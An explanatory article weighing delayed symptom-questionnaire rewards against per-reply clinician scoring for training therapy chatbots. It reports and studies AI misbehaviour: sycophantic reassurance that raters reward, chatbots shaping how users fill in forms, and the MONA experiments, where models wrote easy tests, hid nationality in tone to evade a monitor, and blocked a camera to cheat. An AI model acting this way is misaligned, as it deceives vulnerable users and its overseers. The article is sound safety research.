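# Symptom questionnaires weeks later as the training reward for AI therapy chatbots

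## The questionnaires and how a chatbot is trained on a reward

Therapy chatbots are programs that talk with people, by text or voice, about low mood, anxiety and other troubles. Recent ones run on large language models, which learn to write by predicting text in very large collections of writing. Developers usually train such a model further so that it favours some replies over others, and for that they need a number for how good each reply was. One proposal is to base this number on the symptoms users report on a standard questionnaire some weeks after they start using the chatbot.

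For example, a user fills in the PHQ-9, a nine-item questionnaire on depressive symptoms, before her first conversation with the chatbot and scores 16. After six weeks of conversations, she fills it in again and scores 10. The reward is her starting score minus her later score, which is 6. It applies to everything the chatbot wrote to her in between, including the question that got her talking in the first week and the clumsy reassurance in the third, so nobody has to judge each reply separately.

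The alternative is to have clinicians, users or another language model score each reply when the chatbot gives it, and to use the questionnaires only to test the finished chatbot. The choice between the two approaches depends partly on what a questionnaire score can measure and partly on how a training method uses a single score that arrives weeks later.

### What a score is made of

*The PHQ-9* (Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams, 2001) describes a questionnaire built from the nine symptoms that American psychiatrists used to diagnose depression. Respondents read a list of problems, such as "Feeling tired or having little energy", and mark how often each has bothered them over the last two weeks. "Not at all" counts as 0, "several days" as 1, "more than half the days" as 2 and "nearly every day" as 3, and the score is the sum. *A Brief Measure for Assessing Generalized Anxiety Disorder* (Spitzer,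 Kroenke and colleagues, 2006) introduced the GAD-7, which has seven items on worry, restlessness and fear and uses the same answer options and two-week window.

| | PHQ-9 (depression) | GAD-7 (anxiety) |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 0–27 | 0–21 |
| Minimal | 0–4 | 0–4 |
| Mild | 5–9 | 5–9 |
| Moderate | 10–14 | 10–14 |
| Moderately severe | 15–19 | (no such band) |
| Severe | 20–27 | 15–21 |
| People with the disorder who score 10 or more | 88% | 89% |
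| People without it who score below 10 | 88% | 82% |

The woman in the example has moved from "moderately severe" to the bottom of "moderate". Kroenke and colleagues chose the cutoffs of 5, 10, 15 and 20 partly because they are easy for clinicians to remember, so crossing one shouldn't count for much.

The cutoff of 10 is better supported. The 88% figures come from 580 primary care patients whom a mental health professional interviewed without seeing their scores. *Clinical association between current depressive symptoms and odds ratio product* describes a later meta-analysis of about 44,500 people that found nearly the same accuracy against semi-structured interviews. But the cutoff caught only 67% to 75% of the cases that fully structured interviews identified. A score above 10 also does not establish a diagnosis. Only 41 of the 580 patients had major depression, so the share of high scorers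 who had it ranged from 31% at a cutoff of 9 to 51% at a cutoff of 15.

A reward built on symptom change requires a scale whose score changes when the symptoms change and otherwise stays the same. Both teams acknowledged in their papers that they had not yet tested how well their questionnaires tracked change under treatment. Each questionnaire covers the previous two weeks, so a form filled in at the end of week six reflects a terrible third week only through any effects that last into weeks five and six. Spitzer and colleagues suggested that a shorter window, such as the past week, might work better for treatment trials.

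The total also doesn't show which items changed. Suppose the user's scores for sleep, tiredness, appetite and concentration each drop by two points, while her score on the ninth item, about thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting herself, rises from 0 to 2. Her total falls by six, as before. (Some studies use the PHQ-8, which omits the ninth item, and her score on it would fall by eight.) The *NHS Talking Therapies manual*, NHS England's handbook for public talking-therapy services, lists key symptoms that the GAD-7 omits, including panic attacks, compulsions and avoidance of social situations. A chatbot could help a user a lot with any of these and get little reward for it. Basing the reward on both questionnaires broadens the measure somewhat, although the two overlap. Spitzer and colleagues found a correlation of 0.75 between the GAD-7 and the PHQ-8.

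### How much a score moves by itself

People who answer the same questions twice within a short time give slightly different answers. Kroenke and colleagues compared patients' PHQ-9 answers at the clinic with those they gave a professional by telephone within 48 hours, and found a correlation of 0.84 and almost identical averages. For the GAD-7, 236 patients returned a second form within a week, and the correlation was 0.83. *The reliability and validity of PHQ-9 in patients with major depressive disorder* gives a lower correlation, 0.737, for 54 psychiatric hospital patients who took the PHQ-9 two weeks apart. Some of the difference between their two sets of answers may well reflect real changes in their symptoms rather than noise.

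A little arithmetic turns these correlations into points. If scores in a group have a standard deviation of SD, and the test-retest correlation is r, then two scores from people who have not changed differ with a standard deviation of

SD × √(2 × (1 − r)).

Bauer-Staeb, Kounali and colleagues (2021) reanalysed a British antidepressant trial in *Effective dose 50 method as the minimal clinically important difference*, and its starting scores had an SD of 5.8. Using that as the spread, the formula gives about 3.3 points when r is 0.84 and about 4.2 when r is 0.737. If the errors follow a bell curve, between three and eight in every hundred people whose symptoms had not changed would still show a fall of six points or more. This is only a rough guide to how much of one user's reward could be due to chance, since the reliability figures and the spread come from different groups of patients. Such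 noise averages out over many users, so its main effect is to raise the number of users needed for training.

### When a fall counts as an improvement

NHS England's manual sets the threshold for "reliable change" at six points on the PHQ-9 and four on the GAD-7, to count only changes larger than measurement error would usually produce. Under the manual, a person is a clinical case at a score of 10 or more on the PHQ-9 and at 8 or more on the GAD-7.

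By these rules, the woman who went from 16 to 10 has reliably improved, provided her anxiety score did not rise by four or more points over the same period. She has not recovered, because a score of 10 still counts as a case. She would have been below the threshold if she had ticked "several days" instead of "more than half the days" on one item. A developer who rewards raw points gives the chatbot 6 for her, one who rewards reliable improvement as a yes or no gives it 1, and one who rewards recovery gives it 0. The same two forms can therefore produce three different training signals, and anyone who proposes "symptom change" as the reward has to pick one.

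Bauer-Staeb and colleagues pooled two trials in which 1,122 patients filled in the questionnaires and said whether they felt better. They looked for the fall in score at which a patient had a 50% chance of feeling better. On average it was 3.7 points on the PHQ-9 and 3.3 on the GAD-7, but it depended strongly on the starting score. From a PHQ-9 score of 16, a fall of two points gives a 25% chance of feeling better, five points 50% and nine points 75%, so the woman in the example is a little more likely than not to have noticed an improvement. From a score of 26, it takes a fall of thirteen points to reach a 50% chance. Even when they let the threshold vary with the starting score, it didn't match what patients said in 28% of cases.

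Kounali, Button and colleagues (2022) followed 400 British primary care patients over six weeks in *How much change is enough?* and reached a lower estimate. Among people with moderate symptoms, scores for those who felt better had dropped by about 21% on the PHQ-9 and 27% on the GAD-7, and a fall of under two points was enough to make "better" a more likely answer than "the same". Scores also fell, but by less, among people who said they felt the same. The two estimates differ partly because the patients and methods differ, and there is probably no single correct figure. This complicates training, because a fall of the same number of points does not matter equally to every patient. A reward based on raw points would be the same for a fall from 26 to 20, which most patients would not notice, as for a fall from 16 to 10, which more than half would.

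### Training on a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its outputs. A chatbot chooses its replies using a policy, which assigns a probability to every possible reply given the conversation so far. The model writes replies, each reply or group of replies receives a score called a reward, and the training program adjusts the policy so that replies that did better than expected become more probable and the others less so. Developers usually also limit how far the policy can drift from where it started, because without that limit the model can end up writing nonsense that happens to score well.

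The horizon is how far ahead a reply's consequences count towards its reward. The shortest useful horizon is one reply. Zhang and Ive (2025), in *Context-Emotion Aware Therapeutic Dialogue Generation*, trained GPT-2, a small, old language model, on therapy scenes adapted from the television drama *In Treatment*. Their program scored each reply on its fluency, relevance, empathy and tone, and on whether the model had named the right emotion for the therapist to show. Training improved the model on this last measure, and it named the right emotion 99% of the time, compared with 67% for the original GPT-2. The score did not depend on what the patient said next or on any patient's symptoms.

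When the reward covers a whole conversation, training can favor a question whose answer matters only twenty turns later. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026), Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model on interviews with simulated patients, and an automated rater graded each finished transcript. When psychiatrists played the patients, the trained model typically took 60 turns per interview, compared with 8 for the untrained model. The comparison doesn't show how much of this difference came from grading whole interviews, because the study didn't include a version trained reply by reply.

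Symptom change stretches the horizon to a whole course of conversations. In the simplest version of the method, the program compares the user's improvement, R, with a reference value, b, such as the average improvement among all users. It then pushes the probability of every reply that user received up or down in proportion to

R − b.

If the average user improves by four points, the woman in the example is two points above average, so training makes everything the chatbot wrote to her slightly more probable, including the clumsy reassurance. Another user who improves by one point is three below average, so all the replies he received become less probable, including the good ones. The hope is that, over enough users, the replies that are more common in successful courses will become more probable overall. Working out which of many replies contributed to a late reward is called the credit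 assignment problem, and it gets harder as the delay before the reward gets longer.

One remedy is discounting, which makes a reward count for less the further off it is, but it does not help much here. If each step into the future keeps 99% of the value, the first reply gets less than a thousandth of the credit for a reward that arrives 700 replies later, so the chatbot would learn almost nothing from the questionnaire about how to handle the opening conversation. Without discounting, the first reply and the last get equal credit. The other remedy is a value model, a second model that learns to predict the eventual outcome from a partial conversation. The program can then credit a reply when the prediction rises.

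Simulation lets a model attempt the same case several times. Schmidgall and colleagues used a method that rewards each attempt by comparing it with the others. A real user goes through the six weeks only once, so her improvement has to be compared with other people's or with a prediction.

### What developers reward now

Ash is a therapy chatbot app that the New York startup Slingshot AI launched in July 2025. The most detailed public account of a commercial therapy chatbot's reward is *Training Ash, Slingshot AI’s foundation LLM for psychology*, an undated customer story by Nebius, the cloud company that rents Slingshot its computers. Nebius has an interest in making the work sound impressive, and the story gives no formulas, but it lists what goes into the reward.

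According to Nebius, the heaviest weight goes to a reward model trained on thousands of comparisons by clinical experts. In the usual form of this technique, a clinician looks at two replies to the same message and picks the better one, and a separate model learns to give each reply a score s such that the probability of the clinician preferring A to B is

1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B))).

A reply that scores one unit higher than another then has about a 73% chance of winning the comparison. Once trained, the reward model can score any number of new replies without a clinician. Nebius also says that the comparisons keep Ash in line with good long-term clinical outcomes. That would follow if clinicians could predict from a reply how the user will be doing weeks later, but the customer story gives no evidence that they can.

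The second ingredient is what Nebius calls a value model of engagement, which Slingshot builds from users' ratings, whether they return to the app, and cues in their language. The third is a set of comparative scores from a general-purpose language model. The final reward is a weighted blend of all three, but neither company has published the weights.

Slingshot's own descriptions give less detail. The company's launch statement, *Slingshot Launches Ash, the First AI Designed for Therapy*, describes three phases: training on behavioural health data, adjustment by the company's clinicians, and reinforcement learning from "immediate and longer-term signals", but it does not specify the longer-term signals. *Mental Health Generative AI is Safe, Promotes Social Health, and Reduces Depression and Anxiety* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a study by Slingshot and university researchers, describes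 more than 100,000 hours of transcripts and fine-tuning on clinicians' annotations, but does not specify the reward. The trade publication Tech Brew reported in *This well-funded chatbot wants to be your therapist* that Slingshot uses reinforcement learning from human feedback on user interactions, which is consistent with the Nebius account but adds nothing to it.

Whether a user returns to the app is the longest-term signal that Nebius names, and also the hardest to interpret. A user may come back because the last conversation helped, because she is no better, or because she has grown attached to the app. Slingshot AI is clearly aware of the risk of attachment. Its slides on the US Food and Drug Administration's website list design features that discourage heavy use and encourage time away from the app with other people, and one of its founders told Tech Brew that Ash ends a session once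 the user has made enough progress. If the reward favours returning to the app, it works somewhat against these features. Nothing public shows how Slingshot reconciles the two, though the greater weight on clinicians' judgements may be part of the answer.

No source on Ash names the PHQ-9 or the GAD-7 as part of its reward. A limited search of research papers released since June 2025 found no published example of a language model trained on real users' later scores on either questionnaire. A company could be doing this privately, and "longer-term signals" is vague enough to cover it. The data for such training exist. Hull and colleagues report that Ash users filled in both questionnaires inside the app at the start and again in weeks 2, 4, 6 and 10. Ash's maker already trains the chatbot by reinforcement learning, but the study used these scores only to measure how the users fared.

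## The case for rewarding symptom change weeks later

A user can tell immediately whether a reply was pleasant to read, but no one can tell until later whether it helped. In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) base their argument for a delayed reward on this difference. They accept training on immediate preferences for summarising text or writing code, because people can check the result right away. They object to it for relationships, hard decisions and long-term goals, where the answer a person wants to hear often differs from the one that serves her best.

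Anderson and colleagues want developers to offer at least one mode, open to anyone who chooses it, that aims at users' long-term well-being. Developers would ask consenting users, days or weeks after a conversation, how things had turned out. They would use the answers for evaluation at first, and for training only where researchers had validated them. One objection is that such follow-ups are noisy and a risk to privacy. Anderson and colleagues accept that measurement is difficult, but they point out that companies already optimise for engagement and retention, which can also shape people's lives over the long run, and that nobody audits this.

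Training on the PHQ-9 goes further than they propose. They use "well-being" in a broad, non-clinical sense, meaning how far an interaction supports a person's functioning and life outcomes over time, and they separate this from feeling good. For example, an athlete can be in pain during a workout that she will later be glad she did. They suggest using the PERMA Profiler, a questionnaire on flourishing, and the Satisfaction with Life Scale to evaluate whole studies.

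*Can reinforcement learning effectively prevent depression relapse?* (Byeon, 2025), a short review, suggests that a fall in symptom severity scores could serve as the reward for a system that treats depression. But that system picks from a fixed set of actions, such as proposing an exercise, prompting the patient to write in a journal or changing the time of a notification, while a chatbot chooses among a practically unlimited number of sentences. Rewarding a language model for symptom change therefore combines the clinical reward Byeon suggests with the open-ended conversations that interest Anderson and colleagues.

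People often worry that training a chatbot to improve well-being imposes somebody's values on the user. Anderson and colleagues answer that users should choose the mode, hear the reasons for any pushback and remain free to overrule it. The worry is weaker when the chatbot is trained to reduce symptoms. Someone who opens a therapy app because she is depressed has more or less chosen that goal already, and "fewer symptoms of depression" is much less contested than "a flourishing life".

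### Why the comforting reply keeps winning

Anderson and colleagues give the example of a user who repeatedly asks for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. Suppose the person she is seeing takes a day to answer messages, and she asks the chatbot what this means. The chatbot could give the comforting reply from their paper, "They're probably just busy...don't overthink it." Or it could mention that she asked the same thing on Tuesday, and ask what she would do if the other person weren't interested.

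A rater who sees only that evening's message will usually pick the comforting reply, because it is kind and may well be true, while the other reply risks upsetting her over nothing. If the reward model scores the comforting reply one unit higher, training makes replies like it more probable. The next evening she asks again, and the same comparison gives the same result. After twenty evenings she has received twenty replies that most raters would choose again, and she still hasn't looked honestly at the relationship. No single reply caused this delay, and Anderson and colleagues stress that the comforting answer isn't wrong on its own.

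Adding up the scores for all twenty evenings increases the comforting chatbot's lead from one unit to twenty, so the problem stays hidden. A longer horizon helps only if the reward includes something other than approval each evening.

A questionnaire could provide that. If she is still worrying about the relationship in week six, her GAD-7 score will probably stay high and the chatbot will get little reward, however much she liked its replies. If the more awkward question leads her to talk to the other person and stop worrying, her score falls and the chatbot gets more reward. Much of the appeal for supporters is that nobody has to decide in advance which kind of reply is better. The example is hypothetical, though, and Anderson and colleagues offer no data showing that the awkward question would help her more.

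Grading whole conversations solves only part of this problem. *TherapyGym* (2026) trains a chatbot on conversations with simulated patients, with language models grading its therapeutic skill and safety. Training raised the skill score that human raters gave the chatbot from 0.15 to 0.57 and lowered its rate of safety violations from 0.38 to 0.20. These are large gains in how well the chatbot conducts therapy, but a therapist can conduct a session correctly without the patient getting better. Simulated patients also have no real symptoms to measure six weeks later.

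Commercial incentives also favour the comforting reply. Someone who comes back every evening with the same worry scores well on retention, and Anderson and colleagues note that such measures reward continued use even when less use would be better for the person. This seems to apply to therapy chatbots too, since according to Nebius, users' return to the app counts towards the reward in Ash's training.

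### Whether people judge differently later

Several recent studies suggest that first impressions do not reliably predict later judgements, which is a reason to wait weeks before using a questionnaire. Most of these studies, however, looked at settings unlike therapy.

*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a browser extension that asks people to rate a chatbot conversation when it ends and again later. Eight people used it for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations and collected both ratings for 71 of them, on average 44 hours apart.

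| Rating of the chatbot's answer | Went up later | Went down later | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | above 0.1 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | 0.045 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | above 0.1 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | 0.068 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | 0.083 |

On all five measures, most of the changes were unfavorable to the chatbot. Only the change in trust was statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold, and if the five tests were independent, at least one would be significant by chance about 23% of the time. All 29 changes in clarity were downward, but the result was still not significant, probably because so few people took part.

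The conversations are also a poor match for therapy. Homework made up 69% of them, and questions about relationships were rare. Participants also hadn't always acted on the advice before giving the second rating. The extension prompted them for it when they received an email with wording similar to the conversation, which doesn't prove that they had done anything. The interviews better explain why people changed their minds. One participant had relied on ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy and, with no reason to doubt it, repeated it to colleagues with complete confidence. She lowered her rating after a colleague told her that the policy no longer applied.

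*RLHS* (2025) compares two models, one trained on immediate feedback and the other on feedback that took simulated outcomes into account. Participants consulted a chatbot about a purchase, decided whether to buy and rated their satisfaction. They rated it again after learning more about how the choice would turn out. Satisfaction with the first model dropped sharply in the second rating. The second model scored slightly lower than the first on the immediate rating but clearly higher on the later one. Of this group of studies, this one comes closest to showing that a later reward produces a better adviser. But an experimenter can reveal the consequences of a purchase in a minute, which isn't possible for a conversation about grief.

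Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, studied personal questions, such as whether to leave a job or what a friend's message means. They trained several small language models to give people material for their own judgement instead of a verdict. They then showed 198 people ten questions each, and paired every question with a reply from the original model and a less directive one from the retrained model. Half of the participants chose the reply they preferred, and picked the retrained model's 46% of the time. The other half chose as if they wanted to reason about the situation and develop their own interpretation, and picked the retrained model's reply 53% of the time.

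The majority changed sides, but the difference was only seven percentage points. Both groups answered immediately, so the study compares two instructions and doesn't show anyone changing their mind over time. The second instruction nearly describes the less directive reply, which makes the small difference more surprising. Developers may be more worried that, in the same paper, an existing reward model gave the lowest quality scores to the models that had gone furthest in leaving the judgement to the user. Further training on that reward would probably undo the change.

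*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used far more data, analysing over 500,000 conversations that users of Claude, Anthropic's assistant, had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that could have led them to believe false things, hand over moral judgements or act against their own values. But approval was well below average when the conversation showed that the user had already acted on the assistant's words in this way. Many of these users had sent a message that the assistant drafted, often to a partner or relative, and regretted it immediately.

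That pattern roughly fits the case for a delayed reward, although the ratings come from different people in different conversations. But where users had come to believe something false, approval stayed above average, apparently because they hadn't noticed. Waiting helps only if the person filling in the form notices the harm, or if the harm affects something the form measures.

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) measured well-being itself. At the UK AI Security Institute, they randomly assigned 2,302 people to talk for 20 minutes with OpenAI's GPT-4o, either about their health, career or relationships or, as a control, about their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had asked for advice said they had followed it. Their well-being had dipped after the conversation, but by the follow-up it no longer differed from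 that of people who had talked about hobbies.

A developer who rewarded the chatbot for getting people to act on its advice would have counted this as a success, while one who rewarded mood straight after the conversation would have counted it as a failure, because the hobby chat did better. The follow-up at three weeks supports neither conclusion, which shows that later outcomes can differ from both earlier signals. The trial is weak evidence about six weeks of therapy, though, because one short conversation with members of the general public may be too little to change anybody's well-being.

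### Scores already guide human therapists

The clinical argument is that therapists have used such scores for more than twenty years. *Using Progress Feedback to Enhance Treatment Outcomes* (de Jong, Douglas and colleagues, 2024) reviews the practice. In most current systems, patients fill in a short questionnaire at every session. The more advanced systems compare each patient's scores with a curve based on earlier patients and warn the therapist when someone is doing much worse than expected. Some add tools to help work out what has gone wrong, such as extra questionnaires on the patient's motivation or relationship with the therapist.

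The average benefit is small. The largest meta-analysis in the review, also led by de Jong, pooled 58 studies and found that feedback improved symptoms by 0.15 standard deviations. That is a little under one point on the PHQ-9, using the standard deviation of 5.8 points from the British antidepressant trial. Feedback also cut the odds of dropping out by about a sixth. Meta-analyses of systems with support tools found larger effects for patients who were doing badly, between 0.35 and 0.49 standard deviations, or two to three points. Later trials in the most severely ill groups, such as hospital patients with personality disorders, found no benefit and sometimes possible harm.

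One reason feedback helps may be that therapists are poor at noticing when treatment is failing. Hannan and colleagues, as de Jong and colleagues recount, asked clinicians which of their 550 patients were likely to get worse. The clinicians named three, but 40 had deteriorated by the end of therapy. Supporters of a delayed reward can fairly ask how well clinicians could judge a single reply's effect on a user weeks later if they can't tell which of their own patients are getting worse. But a clinician might be bad at predicting how a patient will fare and still be good at telling a helpful question from a clumsy one.

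Training a chatbot on symptom scores is also very different from showing them to therapists. A therapist who sees that a patient's score has risen can ask why. She may learn that the patient's mother died last week, and carry on as before. A training program receives only the number and uses it to change how the chatbot talks to other people. The feedback trials suggest that a score alone is of limited use, since support tools made a difference and some studies found that warnings without guidance on how to respond brought no benefit and could demoralise therapists. The trials give good reason to think that symptom scores contain information that therapists lack, but they don't show that a program could learn better therapy from the scores alone.

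Another weakness is that most of these studies measured success with the same questionnaire that the therapist saw. Patients who know that their therapist is watching their score may answer with that in mind, and this concern would be stronger for a chatbot trained on the score.

### Is a lower total the right goal?

If all users answered honestly and the chatbot had no influence on how they filled in the form, would a lower total score be the right goal for a developer?

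Very different recoveries can earn the same reward, because the total doesn't show which items changed. There are 18,351 ways to score 10 on the PHQ-9. Two users might start with identical answers, 3 each for low mood and loss of interest and 2 each for sleep, energy, appetite and concentration, for a total of 14. Six weeks later, the first user has regained her interest in things and no longer feels down or hopeless, but her other answers haven't changed. The second no longer has trouble with sleep, energy or appetite, but she still feels hopeless nearly every day. Both now score 8, so the chatbot earns a reward of 6 for each.

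Single items can hide changes too. *Learning When to Ask* (2025), a paper on simulated training for humanoids that conduct mental health interviews, quotes one that covers "Trouble falling or staying asleep, or sleeping too much". A user who goes from lying awake every night to sleeping twelve hours can give the same answer both times. A developer could reduce the first problem by giving some items more weight, but the result would no longer be the score that clinicians have validated.

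Other outcomes don't enter the total. A user may feel less depressed and still be unable to return to work, or may have come to depend on the chatbot. Among conversations that showed strong reliance, Sharma and colleagues found users who consulted the assistant before almost every action, asking, for example, whether to shower or eat first. Such cases were rare, but a user like this could report few symptoms for as long as the chatbot was available, and her case would be rewarded as a success.

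*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a delayed mood measure can miss a harm. The researchers randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to four groups. Three groups discussed personal dilemmas with GPT-4o twelve times over three weeks, each with a different version: one affirmed their views, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. The fourth group used no AI. People rated the affirming version as more helpful after each conversation. But over the three weeks, its users became less satisfied with their dealings with other people than users of the neutral version (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The two groups' emotional well-being didn't differ.

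This evidence is mixed for supporters of a delayed reward. It confirms that users can give higher ratings after each conversation to the version with the worse side effect. But the later measure of well-being didn't detect that effect either, and the PHQ-9 might also have missed it, since none of its items covers how satisfying the respondent finds other people's company. The difference was small, and the participants were members of the public, not patients.

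The usual reply is to measure more outcomes. De Jong and colleagues call for research on quality of life and on functioning at work or school, and Anderson and colleagues would train on several targets at once. The developer then has to decide how much each outcome is worth, which no experiment can settle. Suppose an affirming chatbot lowered the PHQ-9 by one point more than a neutral one and reduced satisfaction with other people by 0.19 points, as in the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues. The neutral chatbot would earn the higher reward only if the developer valued a point of social satisfaction at more than about five points on the PHQ-9. Defenders can fairly add that scoring single replies requires the same kind of choice, because a clinician who compares two replies also weighs comfort against independence without writing down the weights.

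The chatbot gets the same reward whether a user who is well in week six stays well or is depressed again in week sixteen. Byeon notes that most studies in this field are too short to show whether effects last, and lists relapse and quality of life among the outcomes that researchers should assess. To account for relapse, a developer could send another questionnaire after six months and count it towards the reward. But this would add months to an already long delay, and the company might have replaced the model the user talked to before the answers arrived.

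The last difficulty is that the average score can improve while some people get worse. Suppose one version of a chatbot improves the scores of all 100 users by four points. A second version improves 90 users by six points and makes ten worse by six, which is a reliable deterioration by NHS England's threshold. The second version has the higher average improvement, 4.8 points against 4, so training on average symptom change would favour it.

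The developer could count each point of worsening more heavily than a point of improvement. If it counts λ times as much, the second version's average reward becomes

(90 × 6 − 10 × 6 × λ) / 100,

which drops below 4 once λ is greater than about 2.3. Another option is a fixed limit on the share of users who deteriorate. This fits the proposal by Anderson and colleagues, who want training to set explicit bounds on known failures as well as to pursue its targets.

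A limit of zero would be impossible to meet, because some people get worse in any treatment. *A mixed-method investigation of patient monitoring and enhanced feedback in routine practice* cites data on more than 6,000 patients in routine therapy, of whom 56% showed no reliable change and a further 8% reliably deteriorated. *Implementation of a routine outcome monitoring and feedback system for psychotherapy* reports a deterioration rate of 10%. To have an 80% chance of detecting even the difference between 8% and 10% at the usual significance level, a developer would need follow-up scores from about 3,200 users of each version. It would need as many again for every group it wanted to check separately, such as people who start with severe depression.

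## The case for rewarding single replies and keeping questionnaires for testing

Someone can agree that relieving symptoms matters more than pleasing users and still object to training on symptom change. When the reward depends on the user's state weeks later, training reinforces whatever raised the reward, and a chatbot that talks with someone every evening for six weeks can change her in many ways besides relieving her depression. Supporters of rewarding single replies want to avoid reinforcing those other changes by training on experts' judgements of the replies.

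### Rewards that later events cannot change

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compares training a model on scores for its final result (outcome-based feedback) with training it on scores for each step (process-based feedback). In therapy, symptom change is an outcome, while a clinician's judgment of one reply is feedback on the process.

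Their safety argument starts with a hypothetical assistant that interacts repeatedly with the same users and learns from their overall satisfaction. Such an assistant may nudge users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy, because they then report more satisfaction. If evaluators instead score each action separately, the assistant's actions can still change what users want later, but that change comes after the score and cannot raise it. Training therefore does not favour the actions that cause the change.

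Suppose a therapy chatbot remarks in week two that everybody is tired in winter. Because of that remark, the user ticks "several days" for tiredness in week six instead of "nearly every day". She is as tired as before, but her PHQ-9 total is two points lower, and training that rewards drops in the score will make such remarks more likely. A clinician scoring the remark in week two would have judged it as a reply to what she had just written, and her answers in week six would not change that score.

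This argument covers only what training encourages. A chatbot trained on clinicians' verdicts might still make the remark, by accident or because the clinicians liked it.

Uesato and colleagues tested the two kinds of feedback on school mathematics. One model learned only from whether its final answers were right, and another learned from worked solutions written by people. They were wrong about equally often, on 23.5% and 22.3% of problems. But when the answer was right, raters found a mistake in the reasoning in 19.8% of the first model's solutions and 11.4% of the second's. In a problem about face masks, for example, the first model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and still got the right answer. The raters often disagreed about what counted as a mistake, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

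Another result from Uesato and colleagues gives more support to a delayed reward. They trained a model to predict, after each step, whether the final answer would be right. Its predictions matched human verdicts on the steps (85%) more closely than they matched the outcomes it had learned from (77%), so it had learned something about good reasoning from outcomes alone. The researchers warn against expecting this elsewhere, because a wrong step in mathematics rarely leads to the right answer, whereas manipulating users may well raise the satisfaction they report. As a rule of thumb, they suggest using outcomes when a reliable and complete measure exists and judging the process otherwise. The PHQ-9 is fairly reliable, but it is far from a complete measure of how someone is doing.

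### Borrowing an expert's foresight

If experts judged each reply only by how well it suits the moment, the comforting answer about the slow texter would win every evening. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way around this. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and the reward for each step has two parts:

r = r(immediate) + r(approval).

The second part is an overseer's estimate of how much the step improves the prospects for everything that follows. The training program then adjusts each step using only that step's reward, so any planning ahead has to come from the overseer.

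For the user who keeps asking about her ambiguous romance, the overseer would be a clinician who can read the conversations from the nineteen earlier evenings. The clinician would judge which reply is more likely to leave her better off in a month. The more awkward question could then win without anyone waiting for a GAD-7 score, but the clinician would need to do much more than pick the nicer of two messages.

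Farquhar and colleagues prove that under ordinary reinforcement learning, a model at any step could gain reward by controlling all later states and rewards, whereas under MONA it could gain only by controlling the present state and the present reward, including the overseer's approval. A model trained with MONA therefore still has an incentive to write a reply that fools the clinician now, but not to prepare the user to give better scores later.

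The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three artificial settings, using the same scores for both. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a computer program and then wrote the program. It earned reward for correct tests and for code that passed them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write tests that were correct but so easy that poor code could pass. This model earned high reward, but its code did badly on thorough tests that the researchers had kept out of training. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote better code.

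In the second setting, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to pass on the nationality through its tone. It described an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than a Welsh applicant's identical finances. A monitor that searched for mentions of nationality almost never flagged anything. With MONA, nationality did not affect the decisions. In the third setting, a small grid, an agent could block a camera and then collect a reward twice. Again, only the agent with a longer horizon learned to cheat.

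The loan experiment is the most relevant to therapy because each rewritten application looked acceptable and the harm came from its effect on the next step. But the experiment had only two steps and no person for the model to influence.

In a variant of this experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a second, frozen model decide on each rewritten application and used its decision as the approval. The first model went back to hiding nationality in its tone. A therapy developer could run into the same problem by scoring single replies with a value model that predicts week-six PHQ-9 scores. The reward would arrive immediately, but it would still favour anything that had lowered earlier users' scores, including remarks about winter tiredness. The protection holds only if the approval comes from an expert's judgement of what a reply will do, not from how similar replies affected questionnaire scores.

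The drawback is that a model trained with MONA cannot learn a strategy that works for reasons its overseers don't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players at first took for a blunder. If some odd way of talking helped depressed people a great deal, but clinicians marked it down, a model could learn it only from a reward based on symptoms. How much this matters depends on how much clinicians already know about what helps.

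MONA also does not stop a model from earning a good score with a single bad reply, and Farquhar and colleagues give flattery as an example. They did not recommend MONA for the models of early 2025 because they expected that developers could detect and correct cheating in them. Models have become much more capable since then, so that advice may not hold for a chatbot trained today.

A further question is how good the overseer's foresight has to be. In the grid experiment, random errors in the approval made the agent less reliable, but with a well-chosen horizon it still did well without cheating. But clinicians' errors are probably not random. If most clinicians overrate reassurance, collecting more ratings will not correct the mistake.

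In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced the grid experiment's perfect overseer with simple models trained on examples to recognise good and bad behaviour.

| Training on the grid | Cheated | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, perfect overseer | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best learned overseer | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from results that the original team released. The third comes from a single run of 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. The agent mostly failed at the task, and as Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. So the follow-up does not show whether MONA stays safe with an imperfect overseer, only that a weak overseer can make the method nearly useless, which is a serious concern when the overseer is a model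 imitating clinicians.

### What expert judgement has taught chatbots so far

The two most developed experiments in mental health score whole conversations instead of single replies, so a trick that makes a simulated patient more agreeable can still earn reward later in the same conversation. But the reward is final when the conversation ends, so nothing that happens to the patient in the following weeks can raise it. This is compatible with Farquhar and colleagues' advice to make each step as large as the overseer can judge accurately.

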